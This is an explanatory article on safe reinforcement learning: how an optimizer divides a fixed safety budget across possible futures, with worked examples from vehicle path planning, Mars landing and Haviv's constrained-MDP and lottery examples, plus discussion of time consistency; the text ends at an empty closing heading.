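# Letting an Optimized Policy Divide Its Own Safety Budget Across Possible Futures

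## What a safety budget is and how an optimizer divides it

A safety budget is the total risk or expected harm that a designer decides in advance to allow an automated decision-maker. A robotics team might accept a 2% chance that a drone crashes during a survey flight, or a hospital might accept a certain expected number of adverse reactions from a program that recommends doses. An optimizer then searches for the behavior that earns the most reward without exceeding the budget. The designer usually doesn't specify how to divide the risk, so the optimizer may put nearly all of it into one stretch of the flight, one kind of patient or one unlikely turn of events.

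Much of a safety budget's value comes from the freedom to divide it unevenly across situations. Some risks bring far more benefit than others, and an optimizer can compare many more of them than a designer could. But a designer who writes "2%" may be picturing about 2% risk in every situation, which a limit on the total does not require.

The mathematics comes mostly from safe reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn from numerical rewards while respecting limits on harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists uses in spacecraft landing, intensive care, portfolio management and power grids. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in simulation under limits on harm, then ran them on a physical humanoid robot and a small drone.

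### Policies, branches and two kinds of limit

A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation that may arise. Each action in each situation earns a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going, and may also incur a cost, a separate number that measures harm. A branch is one possible future, or a group of possible futures, such as a flight on which the wind picks up. The policy specifies in advance what to do in every branch, although only one branch will happen.

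The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty that maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost under a limit. With $r$ for reward, $c$ for cost, $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the situation and the action at step $t$, and $D$ for the safety budget, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le D .$$

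The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over all possible random outcomes under policy $\pi$. The limit on the right is an expected-cost constraint. Because it averages harm over all branches, low harm in one branch can offset high harm in another.

A chance constraint limits the probability that a failure occurs at all, whatever its size:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{failure at some step}) \le D .$$

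Papers use the word "budget" for different quantities. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses "risk budget" for the permitted failure probability $D$. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses "safety budget" only for the cost that a single run may accumulate, and has a separate symbol for the permitted probability of exceeding it.

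### When a failure probability is an expected cost

If failure ends the run, the chance constraint is a special case of the expected-cost constraint. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the proof. Charge a cost of 1 when the run fails and 0 at every other moment. Since a run can fail only once, its total cost $C$ is either 1 or 0, and the average of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is simply the probability of a 1:

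$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] = 1\cdot\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{failure}) + 0\cdot\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{no failure}) = \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{failure}).$$

Any method for solving CMDPs therefore also handles a limit on the probability of a terminal failure. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) uses this conversion for an exploration vehicle whose mission ends if it hits an obstacle, and *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022) uses it for an aerial vehicle that has to meet a ground vehicle.

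The equality holds only if failure ends the run and the sum is undiscounted. Suppose failure does not end the run, and in 1% of runs a robot strays into a forbidden zone and stays there for ten steps. The probability of a violation is 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1. A limit of 0.02 on the expected count would reject this policy, even though it satisfies a 2% chance constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) state in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the failure probability is at most the expected count. Limiting the expected count is therefore safe but stricter than necessary, which Mestres and colleagues describe as sufficient but not equivalent.

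Discounting can make a policy look safer than it is. Many learning algorithms multiply what happens at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that the distant future weighs less. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the discounted risk can never exceed the true risk and may understate it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 100 counts as about 0.37 of a crash. An optimizer under a discounted limit can therefore gain extra reward by moving its dangerous actions towards the end of the run. Mestres and colleagues bound the resulting error for their own version of the constraint. With a 2% limit, a final step of 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, their formula gives a guarantee of only about 3.4%. They still discount because it worked better in their experiments, and they provide a tighter limit that restores the original guarantee.

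### The shadow price of risk

To see how an optimizer divides a budget, group the possible futures into branches. Branch $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, which the policy cannot influence. Let $d_i$ be the conditional risk in that branch, meaning the probability of failure once the policy has reached it (Ayton and Williams call this "execution risk"). Let $R_i(d_i)$ be the most reward the policy can expect there if it accepts that much risk. The optimizer solves

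$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_n} \sum_i p_i R_i(d_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i d_i \le D .$$

Assume that each $R_i$ is concave, so that every further bit of risk buys less reward than the one before. The usual method attaches a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint and looks for the point where the derivatives of

$$\sum_i p_i R_i(d_i) + \lambda\Big(D - \sum_i p_i d_i\Big)$$

are zero. For each branch this gives $p_i R_i'(d_i) = \lambda p_i$, and after dividing both sides by $p_i$,

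$$R_i'(d_i) = \lambda .$$

At the optimum, the last unit of conditional risk adds the same amount of reward, $\lambda$, in every branch that takes some risk but is not certain to fail. A branch gets no risk if even the first unit would add less than $\lambda$.

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the shadow price of risk, the extra reward the optimizer could gain from one more unit of safety budget. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) uses it as a market price. The user fixes the total supply of risk, several planning agents bid for shares of it, and the price moves until demand matches supply. Those agents all act in the same mission, so the algorithm has no branch probabilities, but the condition for the optimum is the same. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) shows that, for a policy that faces branching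 futures, a single multiplier is the price at every state the optimal policy can reach.

The equal-price rule assumes that each $R_i$ is concave, which can fail in practice. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) derives the rule for pricing experiments that put revenue at risk and calls it the textbook benchmark, but does not recommend it because the cost measure in that application lacks the required shape. In a CMDP, randomization can make $R_i$ concave, because a policy that tosses a coin between two courses of action gets the average of their rewards at the average of their risks.

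The probability $p_i$ cancels because it scales both the budget a branch uses and the reward it yields. In a branch that occurs once in a thousand runs, one percentage point of conditional risk uses a thousandth of a point of budget and yields a thousandth of the reward. The reward per unit of budget is the same as in a common branch, so rarity gives the optimizer no reason to be more or less careful. Rarity does raise the limit on conditional risk, since the budget implies only that $d_i \le D/p_i$. With a 2% budget, a branch of probability 0.9 can carry a conditional risk of at most 2.2%, a branch of probability 0.1 can carry 20%, and in any branch of probability 0.02 or less the policy could fail every time without exceeding the budget.

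### An example with two branches

Suppose the budget is a 2% probability of failure and the policy can take one risky act in each of two branches. Without those acts, it never fails. The rewards are averages that already account for failures.

| | Common branch | Rare branch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the branch | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward added by the risky act | 5 | 100 |
| Conditional risk of the act | 2% | 20% |
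| Budget used, in percentage points | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Expected reward gained | 4.5 | 10 |
| Expected reward per point of budget | 2.5 | 5 |

Taking both acts would use 3.8 points, so the optimizer has to choose. It uses the whole budget on the rare branch, which yields twice as much per point. The policy therefore takes no risk in nine runs out of ten and a 20% risk of failure in the other, ten times the headline figure.

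A policy could instead keep the conditional risk at 2% in both branches by always taking the common act and, on reaching the rare branch, taking the risky act one time in ten. This policy also uses exactly 2 points of the budget, but its expected gain is 5.5 instead of 10. Over a thousand runs, each policy fails about twenty times. Under the even division, eighteen of those failures happen in the common branch and two in the rare one, while under the optimizer's division all twenty happen in the rare branch.

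The division is lopsided even without all-or-nothing acts. With smooth rewards $R_i = k_i\sqrt{d_i}$, where $k = 1$ in the common branch and $k = 10$ in the rare one, the equal-price rule makes $d_i$ proportional to $k_i^2$. The conditional risk is then about 0.18% in the common branch and 18% in the rare one. If the rare branch has probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, its conditional risk rises to 100%.

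Whether this is a problem depends on what the branches are. If every failure destroys one identical drone, the optimizer has nearly doubled the reward while losing the same number of drones, and there is little to object to. But if the rare branch is the one day in ten when a crowd stands under the flight path, the same policy makes the drone fly dangerously only when people are below it.

### What to ask of a division

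The second case is an example of gaming the allocation, which means that the policy meets the limit as written but defeats its purpose. This requires no intent, since the optimizer only solved the problem it was given. When judging a division, it helps to ask separately whether the policy meets the limit as written, whether the designer would accept its conduct in each branch, and whether the limit still holds when the policy replans or the estimates are wrong.

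Calculation or testing can show whether a policy meets its safety limit as written, and a policy can exceed that limit for reasons unrelated to how it divides risk among possible futures. In *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) gave two planners a 10% limit on the chance of destroying a simulated robot in a maze full of traps. With the same number of simulations per move, their own planner lost the robot in 0.1% of a thousand episodes and the older one in 65%. The older planner was too slow to find a good route in the time it had.

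The total risk doesn't show whether the policy behaves acceptably in each branch, because very different conditional risks can add up to the same total. A designer who cares about the conditional risks can impose a recursive constraint, a limit that the planner checks again at every point the policy can reach. Geibel and Wysotzki's formulation allows this by requiring the risk to stay below a threshold from every state in a set that the designer chooses. The set may contain only the starting state or every state short of failure. In one experiment, an agent moved through a six-by-six grid with dangerous cells along two edges, and 21% of its moves went astray. They limited the risk from each of the 25 safe cells to 13%. The policy that ignored risk earned an average reward of 0.46 and exceeded the limit in two cells, while the most cautious policy stayed within it everywhere and earned 0.442.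 Protecting every cell therefore reduced the reward by at most 4%. In the two-branch example the reduction is 45%, so the loss from a recursive constraint has to be calculated case by case.

Replanning raises the issue of time consistency, which means that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best, by the same criterion, at every later point. A planner that reaches the rare branch and applies the 2% limit afresh will refuse the 20% risk, although the original plan depended on it. Replanning can also loosen a limit. Brázdil and colleagues describe an agent with a 60% limit that takes an action with a 50% chance of failure and survives. From then on it may risk only 20%, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If it started again with the full 60%, the overall risk would be 80%.

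Wrong estimates do the most damage when the budget is divided most unevenly. If the rare branch turns out to have probability 0.3, the optimizer's policy fails in 6% of runs, while the even division still fails in 2% because its conditional risk is the same in every branch. Its failure rate does depend on that conditional risk, and an optimizer choosing among many acts will tend to favor acts whose risk has been underestimated.

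### Setting, dividing and measuring

Using a safety budget involves setting the total, dividing it, and measuring how much of it each action uses. An optimizer that divides the budget takes over only the second of these tasks. In Ono and Williams's market, the user sets the total, bidding divides it, and a model of how likely each agent is to fail provides the measurements.

One program can also do more than one of these jobs. The planner of Brázdil and colleagues divides the remaining risk at each step and measures risk with a predictor trained on its own experience, which is faster but gives up formal guarantees. When its estimates indicate that no available plan can meet the limit, it raises the limit to the lowest risk it estimates is achievable and continues. This is a sensible fallback for a robot that has to act, but it means the planner is then also setting the total budget.

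Controlling how risk is measured can amount to controlling the total risk, even when nobody changes the limit. In the two-branch example, if the planner records the rare act's risk as 10% when it is really 20%, the act appears to use 1 point of budget instead of 2. The planner allocates the other point to the common act, which it takes five times in nine, and calculates a total failure probability of exactly 2%. The true probability is 3%, and the policy is the same one the optimizer would have chosen with correct estimates and a 3% budget.

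## Planning a vehicle's path under a limit on total collision risk

The case for letting an optimizer divide a safety budget is strongest when every failure is equally bad. Hitting the seafloor wrecks a robot submarine whether it happens early or late in the mission, and the operator mainly cares about the total probability of losing the vehicle. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, therefore limit the probability of a collision over the whole mission and let the planner allocate that risk over time.

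A race car illustrates the idea. The driver wants to finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Because the car never goes exactly where the driver steers it, the planned path has to keep a margin from the walls. A uniform margin forces the car to swing wide at the corner. Driving close to the wall saves time at the corner but almost none on a straight, so a margin that is narrow at the corner and wide on the straights gives a shorter path with no more total risk.

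### From one limit to many

A planner cannot easily compute the probability of hitting something at some point on the way, because it depends on the vehicle's position at every step at once. Boole's inequality gets round this. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Let $F_{t,j}$ be the event that the vehicle is on the wrong side of boundary $j$ at step $t$, and give each such event its own share $\delta_{t,j}$ of the safety budget $D$. If the planner keeps every event within its share, and the shares add up to no more than $D$, then

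$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any collision}) \;\le\; \sum_{t,j}\mathbb{P}(F_{t,j}) \;\le\; \sum_{t,j}\delta_{t,j} \;\le\; D .$$

The list of shares is the risk allocation. Boole's inequality holds whether or not the events are independent, and it never understates the total risk. If twenty independent events each have a probability of 0.25%, the probability that at least one happens is 4.88%, slightly less than the 5% that the inequality gives. If the twenty always happened together, that probability would be only 0.25%. Collisions at neighboring steps tend to occur together, because a vehicle that has drifted too close to a wall is usually still too close a moment later.

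Each share then becomes a distance. If the vehicle's deviation from its planned path follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the planned path must stay at least

$$m = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

from the boundary, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With the margins fixed, chance drops out of the problem and an ordinary path planner can solve it. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a teaching note, derive this formula and suggest picturing the car's run as about five moments, each with its own share.

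Suppose that $\sigma$ is half a meter and the five moments split the 0.1% equally. Each gets 0.02%, which requires a margin of 1.77 meters. At the corner, the fastest path runs along the margin and uses the whole share. On the straights, it may stay so far from the walls that the risk at each of the other four moments is only 0.001%. The true total is then at most 0.024%, so more than three quarters of the budget is unused, but the car must still keep the full 1.77-meter margin at the corner.

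### Moving unused risk to where it helps

Ono and Williams's procedure, iterative risk allocation, finds the unused risk and moves it:

1. Give every limit an equal share and find the best path under the resulting margins.
2. Work out the actual risk at each limit. A limit binds if the path touches its margin, so that the actual risk equals the share.
3. Lower the share of every limit that does not bind to a weighted average of its old share and its actual risk.
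4. Divide the freed risk equally among the limits that do bind, and solve again.

The procedure stops when another round brings almost no improvement, or when all or none of the limits bind. In the race-car example, suppose the weighted average puts 30% on the old share, a setting Ono and Williams used, and the actual risk on the straights stays at 0.001% per moment. The shares then change as follows.

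| | Share at the corner | Share at each other moment | Margin at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.020% | 0.020% | 1.77 m |
| After one round | 0.073% | 0.0067% | 1.59 m |
| After two rounds | 0.089% | 0.0027% | 1.56 m |
| Eventually | 0.096% | 0.001% | 1.55 m |

No round can make the plan worse. When a share that does not bind is lowered, the current path is still allowed as long as the new share stays above the actual risk, and it is still the best path because the change only removes alternatives. Raising the shares that do bind only adds options.

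This guarantees steady improvement but not the best possible split. Later in 2008, Ono and Williams proved in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that choosing the shares is a convex problem if the motion is linear, the disturbances are normally distributed, the cost and the permitted region are convex, and the budget is at most 50%. Under these conditions, a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best split. An obstacle in the middle of the route makes the permitted region non-convex, because the vehicle can pass on either side. Even in the convex case, the procedure can stop before it finds the best split. It moves only unused risk, so it stops once every limit binds, even if shifting a little risk from one corner to another would save time. This mattered little in 237 random test problems, where the procedure's average cost was 0.0906, compared with 0.0957 and 0.0978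 for two standard search methods that took about 80 to 90 times as long.

### How much the better split gains

The first test used a simulated underwater vehicle and a real map of the seafloor in Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to stay as close to the bottom as possible for 100 seconds, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. Ono and Williams report an average height of 55.2 meters with iterative risk allocation and 99.3 meters with an older method that treats every step alike. The true probability of a collision was 3.7% with iterative risk allocation and below 0.001% with the older method. A third planner, which worked from random samples, averaged 51.1 meters, but its collision probability was 8.5%, above the limit.

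Only some of those 44 meters come from the uneven split. The older method also uses a much cruder bound than Boole's inequality, based on an ellipsoid fitted around the vehicle's likely positions. Vitus and Tomlin, in *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control*, compared the two bounds on a small example with two constraints. The ellipsoid bound was 72.9% too conservative, while Boole's inequality with an equal split was only 0.7% too conservative. A better bound can therefore account for much of an improvement that seems to come from dividing the risk better.

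*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) gives a cleaner comparison because it uses Boole's inequality in both versions and changes only the split. Covariance steering means controlling the spread of a vehicle's possible positions as well as their average. In the paper's simulation, one spacecraft approaches another and must stay inside its line of sight for fifteen steps, with a total failure probability of at most 3%. The true failure probability was 1.23% with an equal split and 2.998% with the optimized split, which used almost all of the permitted risk.

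Pilipovsky and Tsiotras report that optimizing the split only slightly improved the objective, which combined control effort with distance from the target, while the probability of failure rose by a factor of 2.4. They regard the equal split as overly conservative, and by the usual standard it is, because it left 1.77 percentage points of the allowed 3% unused. But leaving that risk unused also made the vehicle safer. A hard limit puts no penalty on risk below it, so an optimizer will use all the remaining risk for any gain, however small. To avoid this, a designer can keep the limit and add a penalty for failure to the objective. The planner then leaves some of the allowed risk unused wherever the gain from taking it is smaller than the penalty. Ono and Williams chose a limit partly because it is hard to weigh a scientific discovery against the loss of a vehicle, but even a rough penalty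 would rule out the worst trade-offs.

Unused budget also protects against errors in the model. If the race car's true deviations are 20% larger than the planner assumes, the bound on its crash probability rises from 0.024% to about 0.23% under the equal split, and from 0.1% to about 0.56% under the optimized one. Both bounds then exceed the limit, but the optimized plan's bound exceeds it by much more.

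### Vehicles that trade risk

The same reasoning applies when several vehicles share one risk budget. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, describe two unmanned aircraft at a forest fire, one dropping water and the other monitoring the fire. The mission fails if either crashes. Both work better at low altitude, where they are more likely to hit the ground, but flying low helps the water tanker much more.

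Ono and Williams divide the risk through a market of the kind described earlier, in which the price moves until demand matches the budget. At each price $p$, aircraft $i$ works out how much risk $\Delta_i$ it would buy by minimizing its own cost plus what it pays:

$$\min_{\Delta_i}\; J_i(\Delta_i) + p\,\Delta_i ,$$

where $J_i(\Delta_i)$ is the lowest cost the aircraft can achieve with that much risk. The payment exists only inside the calculation. Economists call the price adjustment tâtonnement, French for "groping", and the price it settles on is the shadow price of risk.

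In the simulation, the total budget was a 0.1% chance of losing either aircraft, and the designers penalized altitude a hundred times as heavily for the tanker as for the scout. The tanker received 99.2% of the risk and the scout 0.8%. The tanker took 99.9% of its risk directly above the fire and flew high everywhere else. The total penalty was within 0.01% of a central planner's. With eight vehicles, the market took 37.5 seconds on average, compared with 318.5 for the central planner, and the vehicles only had to exchange prices and demands.

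This division is hard to fault for two unmanned aircraft, at least if losing either one is equally bad. Ono and Williams also say that the same limit suits a crewed mission, where the loss of any one crew member counts as failure. The calculation is the same for a crew, but it raises a different objection, because a limit on the chance of losing anyone doesn't restrict how unequally the crew members share the danger. The optimizer would give nearly all of the danger to whoever has the most useful dangerous job.

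### Equal budgets, unequal risk

Two plans with the same risk budget can differ greatly in how often they fail. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, shows this with conformal prediction, a method that sets safety margins from a model's past errors without assuming a particular distribution for those errors. The output of a simulated test system starts at 0.1 and must stay below 0.7 for four steps. The planner picks the largest constant input that keeps the predicted output plus the margin under the limit at every step. Calafiore set the margins from 120 past prediction runs and divided the same nominal budget of 22% in three ways.

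| Split of the budget | Shares for steps 1 to 4 | Average input | True violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 0.349 | 1.74% |
| Equal | 5.5% each | 0.333 | 1.23% |
| Decreasing | 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The increasing split led to seven times as many violations as the decreasing one. The output rises over the four steps, from a predicted 0.20 at the first to 0.39 at the fourth with the average input from the increasing split, so the late margins determine how large the input can be. A large share at the first step goes unused, as it does on the race car's straight, because the process is far from the limit. The decreasing split puts its largest shares at the start and its smallest at the end, where small shares restrict the plan.

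All three rates are also far below 22%, for several reasons. The 22% guarantee has to hold with more than 90% confidence from only 120 runs, so the margins allow for an unlucky sample. On average, the chances of exceeding the margin at each of the four steps add up to about 8%. Some runs exceed it at more than one step, so the chance of exceeding any of the margins is only about 6%, and was nearly the same for all three splits. In the planning problem, only upward errors do harm, and only when the output is already close to the limit. The violation rate therefore depends on how the plan uses the margins as well as on how often the predictions miss by more than the margins, and the budget bounds only the frequency of those misses.

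Calafiore chose the three splits by hand. An optimizer choosing among them for performance would pick the increasing split, which permits the largest input but has the highest violation rate, though still well within the budget. A designer who had seen the system run safely under an equal split would be wrong to attribute the low failure rate to the 22% limit, because the rate changes with the split.

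### Splits that depend on what the vehicle observes

In all these examples the planner fixes the shares before the vehicle sets off. The vehicle may still react to events. Vitus and Tomlin's controller, for instance, takes measurements and steers back towards the planned path after a disturbance, but the share for each constraint does not change. A fixed share limits the average risk over everything that may have happened by that step. If a strong gust occurs in 1% of runs, a share of 0.1% permits a 10% risk of collision after the gust and none otherwise.

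*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) computes a full policy instead of dividing the allowed risk into fixed shares. The policy is a table that gives the best action for every position the craft could be in at each step. A Mars landing needs such a policy because the craft can't wait for instructions from Earth. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, a radio signal took 14 minutes to travel between the planets, and the descent took only seven.

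They compute the policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and needs a constraint that adds up step by step. "No failure at any step" does not add up in this way. They therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which by Boole's inequality is never less than the probability of failure. With $I_k$ equal to 1 if the craft is in an unsafe position at step $k$ and 0 otherwise, the constraint becomes

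$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k I_k\Big] \;\le\; D ,$$

and the problem is now a CMDP. The planner charges a penalty $\lambda$ for each unsafe step and finds the best policy at that price. If the expected number of unsafe steps exceeds $D$, it raises $\lambda$, and otherwise it lowers it, usually settling within 10 to 30 rounds. Nobody assigns a share to any step or position. The risk in each follows from charging the same price everywhere.

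Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps is only slightly stricter than limiting the probability of failure directly. In a path-planning test with a 10% limit, the expected number of unsafe steps was 0.087 and the true probability of failure was 8.05%. With a 1% limit, the true probability was 0.81%.

For the Mars landing, Ono and colleagues used a square of real terrain two kilometers on each side. The lander could correct its course three times, and the goal was to minimize how far the rover would then have to drive to reach a set of scientific targets.

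| Limit on failure | Computed failure probability | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

Under the 0.1% limit on collision risk, the planner left most of the allowed risk unused. As the penalty on risk increases, the best aiming point jumps from one scientific target to another with fewer obstacles around it. The risk drops abruptly at that jump, so no penalty produces a risk of exactly 0.1%.

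The value of $\lambda$ also helps whoever sets the total risk limit. At the 1% limit $\lambda$ was about 725, so allowing another percentage point of risk would shorten the drive by roughly seven meters. Tightening the limit to 0.1% adds about the same distance and cuts the chance of losing the lander from one in a hundred to about one in six thousand. Few mission planners would keep the 1% limit after seeing those figures. In practice, people have set this limit. For the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, ground operators checked the probability of a safe landing against thresholds of 91% and 96% when deciding whether to correct the course before entry.

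A policy of this kind meets its risk limit only when the risk is calculated at the start. In the Mars model, the first correction can move the landing point by up to three kilometers but leaves an error of up to about 500 meters. The other two corrections can move the landing point by at most 20 and 6 meters. If the error carries the lander over a wide field of boulders, the lander may be almost certain to crash. A 1% limit at the start allows this as long as it happens rarely enough.

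## The lottery example: a limit on average risk that vanishes in unlikely futures

When a limit applies to the average over all futures, the harm it permits in one future depends on what happens in the others. Haviv (1996) used a very small example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* to show that such a limit can rule out a sensible choice. Chong and colleagues later built a companion example about a lottery winner, in which the same kind of limit permits anything.

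Haviv's process starts at a state $x$. With probability 1/2, it enters chain 1, a group of states it never leaves, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the policy does. Otherwise, it reaches a state $y$, where the policy makes its only decision. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, which earns \$10 per step and has few bad states. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, which earns \$20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The designer limits the expected share of time in bad states to 12.5%.

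Considered alone, $b$ looks fine, since it pays twice as much and its 10% is below the limit. But the average over both halves would be $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which is too high, so the policy has to choose $a$. Writing $d$ for the share of bad time after $y$, the limit leaves room for

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5\,d \le 0.125 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \le 0.05 .$$

The same calculation works for any branch. Let $L$ be the overall limit, $p$ the probability of the branch and $m$ the average harm in all the other branches. Then $p\,d + (1-p)\,m \le L$, which rearranges to

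$$d \;\le\; L - C, \qquad C = -\frac{1-p}{p}\,(L-m) .$$

Chong and colleagues call $C$ the residual slackness. In Haviv's example, the other branch exceeds the limit by 0.075, so $C = 0.075$ and the limit at $y$ tightens from 0.125 to 0.05. If the other branches stay below the limit, $C$ is negative and the limit loosens. The factor $(1-p)/p$ then matters a great deal because it grows without bound as the branch becomes less likely.

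### Bellman's principle and time consistency

Bellman's principle holds that a policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it can reach. Without a constraint, the highest expected reward $V^*$ from a state $s$ satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\big\{\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \,\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is why dynamic programming can solve each state once, whatever path led there. Haviv's example breaks the principle. A planner that starts at $y$ with a 12.5% limit chooses $b$, while one that arrives at $y$ from $x$ has to choose $a$.

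The example also lacks time consistency. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, defines this as the requirement that the best decision in any state not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. Once the process is at $y$, it cannot enter chain 1, yet chain 1 is the only reason to reject $b$. Shapiro considers the requirement closely related to Bellman's principle but not identical to it, and notes that a planner can still carry out a policy that fails it.

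The planner may not do so. Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2011), in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, interpret a policy as time consistent if and only if the decision-maker will actually implement the decisions it plans for later. In Haviv's example, a planner that recalculates at $y$ with the original limit switches to $b$, and the expected share of bad time rises to 15%.

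Sticking to the plan can also look absurd. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) describes a planner that must keep the variance of its total cost below 25. The first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second step always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is exactly 25, which violates the limit. The planner can meet the limit by choosing a second step that costs 20 whenever the first step costs 0. The total is then always 20 and the variance is zero, but the planner wastes 10 every time it gets lucky on the first step.

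Haviv's structure, in which the process ends up in one of several groups of states and cannot leave for another, is common in robotics. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that it occurs whenever a robot has to reach a target while keeping its chance of entering an unsafe region below some limit, because the process ends in either the target or the unsafe region.

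### The lottery winner

In the example that Chong and colleagues call "squander or save", a person wins a lottery with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A winner decides whether to squander the money, and a loser decides whether to buy a yacht. Each choice determines how enjoyable the person's life is and how likely they are to go broke before retirement. The overall chance of going broke must not exceed 0.3.

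A loser who buys the yacht goes broke with probability 0.4, and one who doesn't with probability 0.2. Nearly everyone loses, so buying the yacht would break the limit. Losers who go without it stay 0.1 below the limit, and the winner can use what they leave:

$$\varepsilon\,d + (1-\varepsilon)\times 0.2 \le 0.3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \le 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon} .$$

In terms of residual slackness, $C = 0.1\,(1 - 1/\varepsilon)$, which becomes more and more negative as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

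| Probability of winning | $C$ | Highest permitted chance that a winner goes broke |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1/8 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1/11 | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1/1000 | −99.9 | 100.2 |

Chong and colleagues state that the winner squanders when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/11, the point at which $C$ equals −1. But the limit already disappears at $\varepsilon = 1/8$, where the permitted probability given by the formula reaches 1 and so rules nothing out.

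The winner's freedom to take risks comes entirely from the losers' caution and the rarity of winning, so it would be just as large if the prize were one dollar.

### What is wrong with the limit

Haviv thinks the constraint has the wrong form. Intuition favors $b$ at $y$, but the constraint forbids it because of events elsewhere.

Chong and colleagues first defend the original plan. They prove that, when a shadow price of risk exists, the plan is still optimal at every state it can reach, provided that the residual limit replaces the original one. The reason is that if another course of action from $y$ met the residual limit and earned more, the planner could substitute it into the original plan. The plan would then earn more and still meet the overall limit, so the original could not have been the best. On this view, Bellman's principle still holds, because it requires the remaining decisions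 to be optimal but doesn't require the problem to stay the same.

They then accept much of Haviv's complaint, writing that one could reasonably object to a constraint changing because of what happened in the past. They use the lottery to show how large the change can be.

As in the earlier drone example, whether the residual limit is sensible depends on what the harm is. If each run of Haviv's process is a factory and a regulator cares about total pollution, the factories that can cut back should make up for those that can't, and $a$ is the right choice. But if the limit protects the people who live next to each factory, it makes no sense to tighten the limit at one site because another is dirtier, or to abolish it at a site of a rare type because all the others are clean.

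### Limits on every realized path

Haviv's remedy is a sample-path constraint, which requires that, with probability one, the share of time in bad states stays within the limit on the path that occurs. A policy meets this constraint at the start if and only if it meets it at every state it can reach, so the two viewpoints no longer conflict, and the lottery winner may no longer squander.

A variant of the lottery shows why this approach is attractive. Winners and losers both decide whether to buy the same yacht, which only a winner can afford. Under a sample-path constraint, the winner buys it and the loser doesn't. The winner has more freedom here too, but only because the purchase is less dangerous for someone with more money.

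The remedy makes Haviv's own problem impossible to solve. Half of all paths enter chain 1, where the share of bad time is 20%, so no policy can keep that share below 12.5% on every path. Haviv noticed this but did not resolve it.

Sample-path constraints also don't suit failures that happen only once. A single path can spend 10% of its time in bad states, but a drone either crashes on a given flight or it doesn't, so a 2% limit on every path would forbid crashes altogether. The lottery example avoids this problem only because it represents the chance of going broke as the share of time a person spends in "broke" states.

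A rule this strict can eliminate all of the reward. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, study policies whose total benefit has to reach a threshold even if the model of the world is somewhat wrong. In one small example, the best policy that reaches the threshold on every path earns a reward of 0, while a policy that reaches it only on average earns 1/2. They also explain why randomizing does not help a planner under the stricter rule. Mixing a risky action with a safe one can bring the average within the limit, but the limit is still violated on the branch where the risky action is chosen.

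### Limits on what a decision can still change

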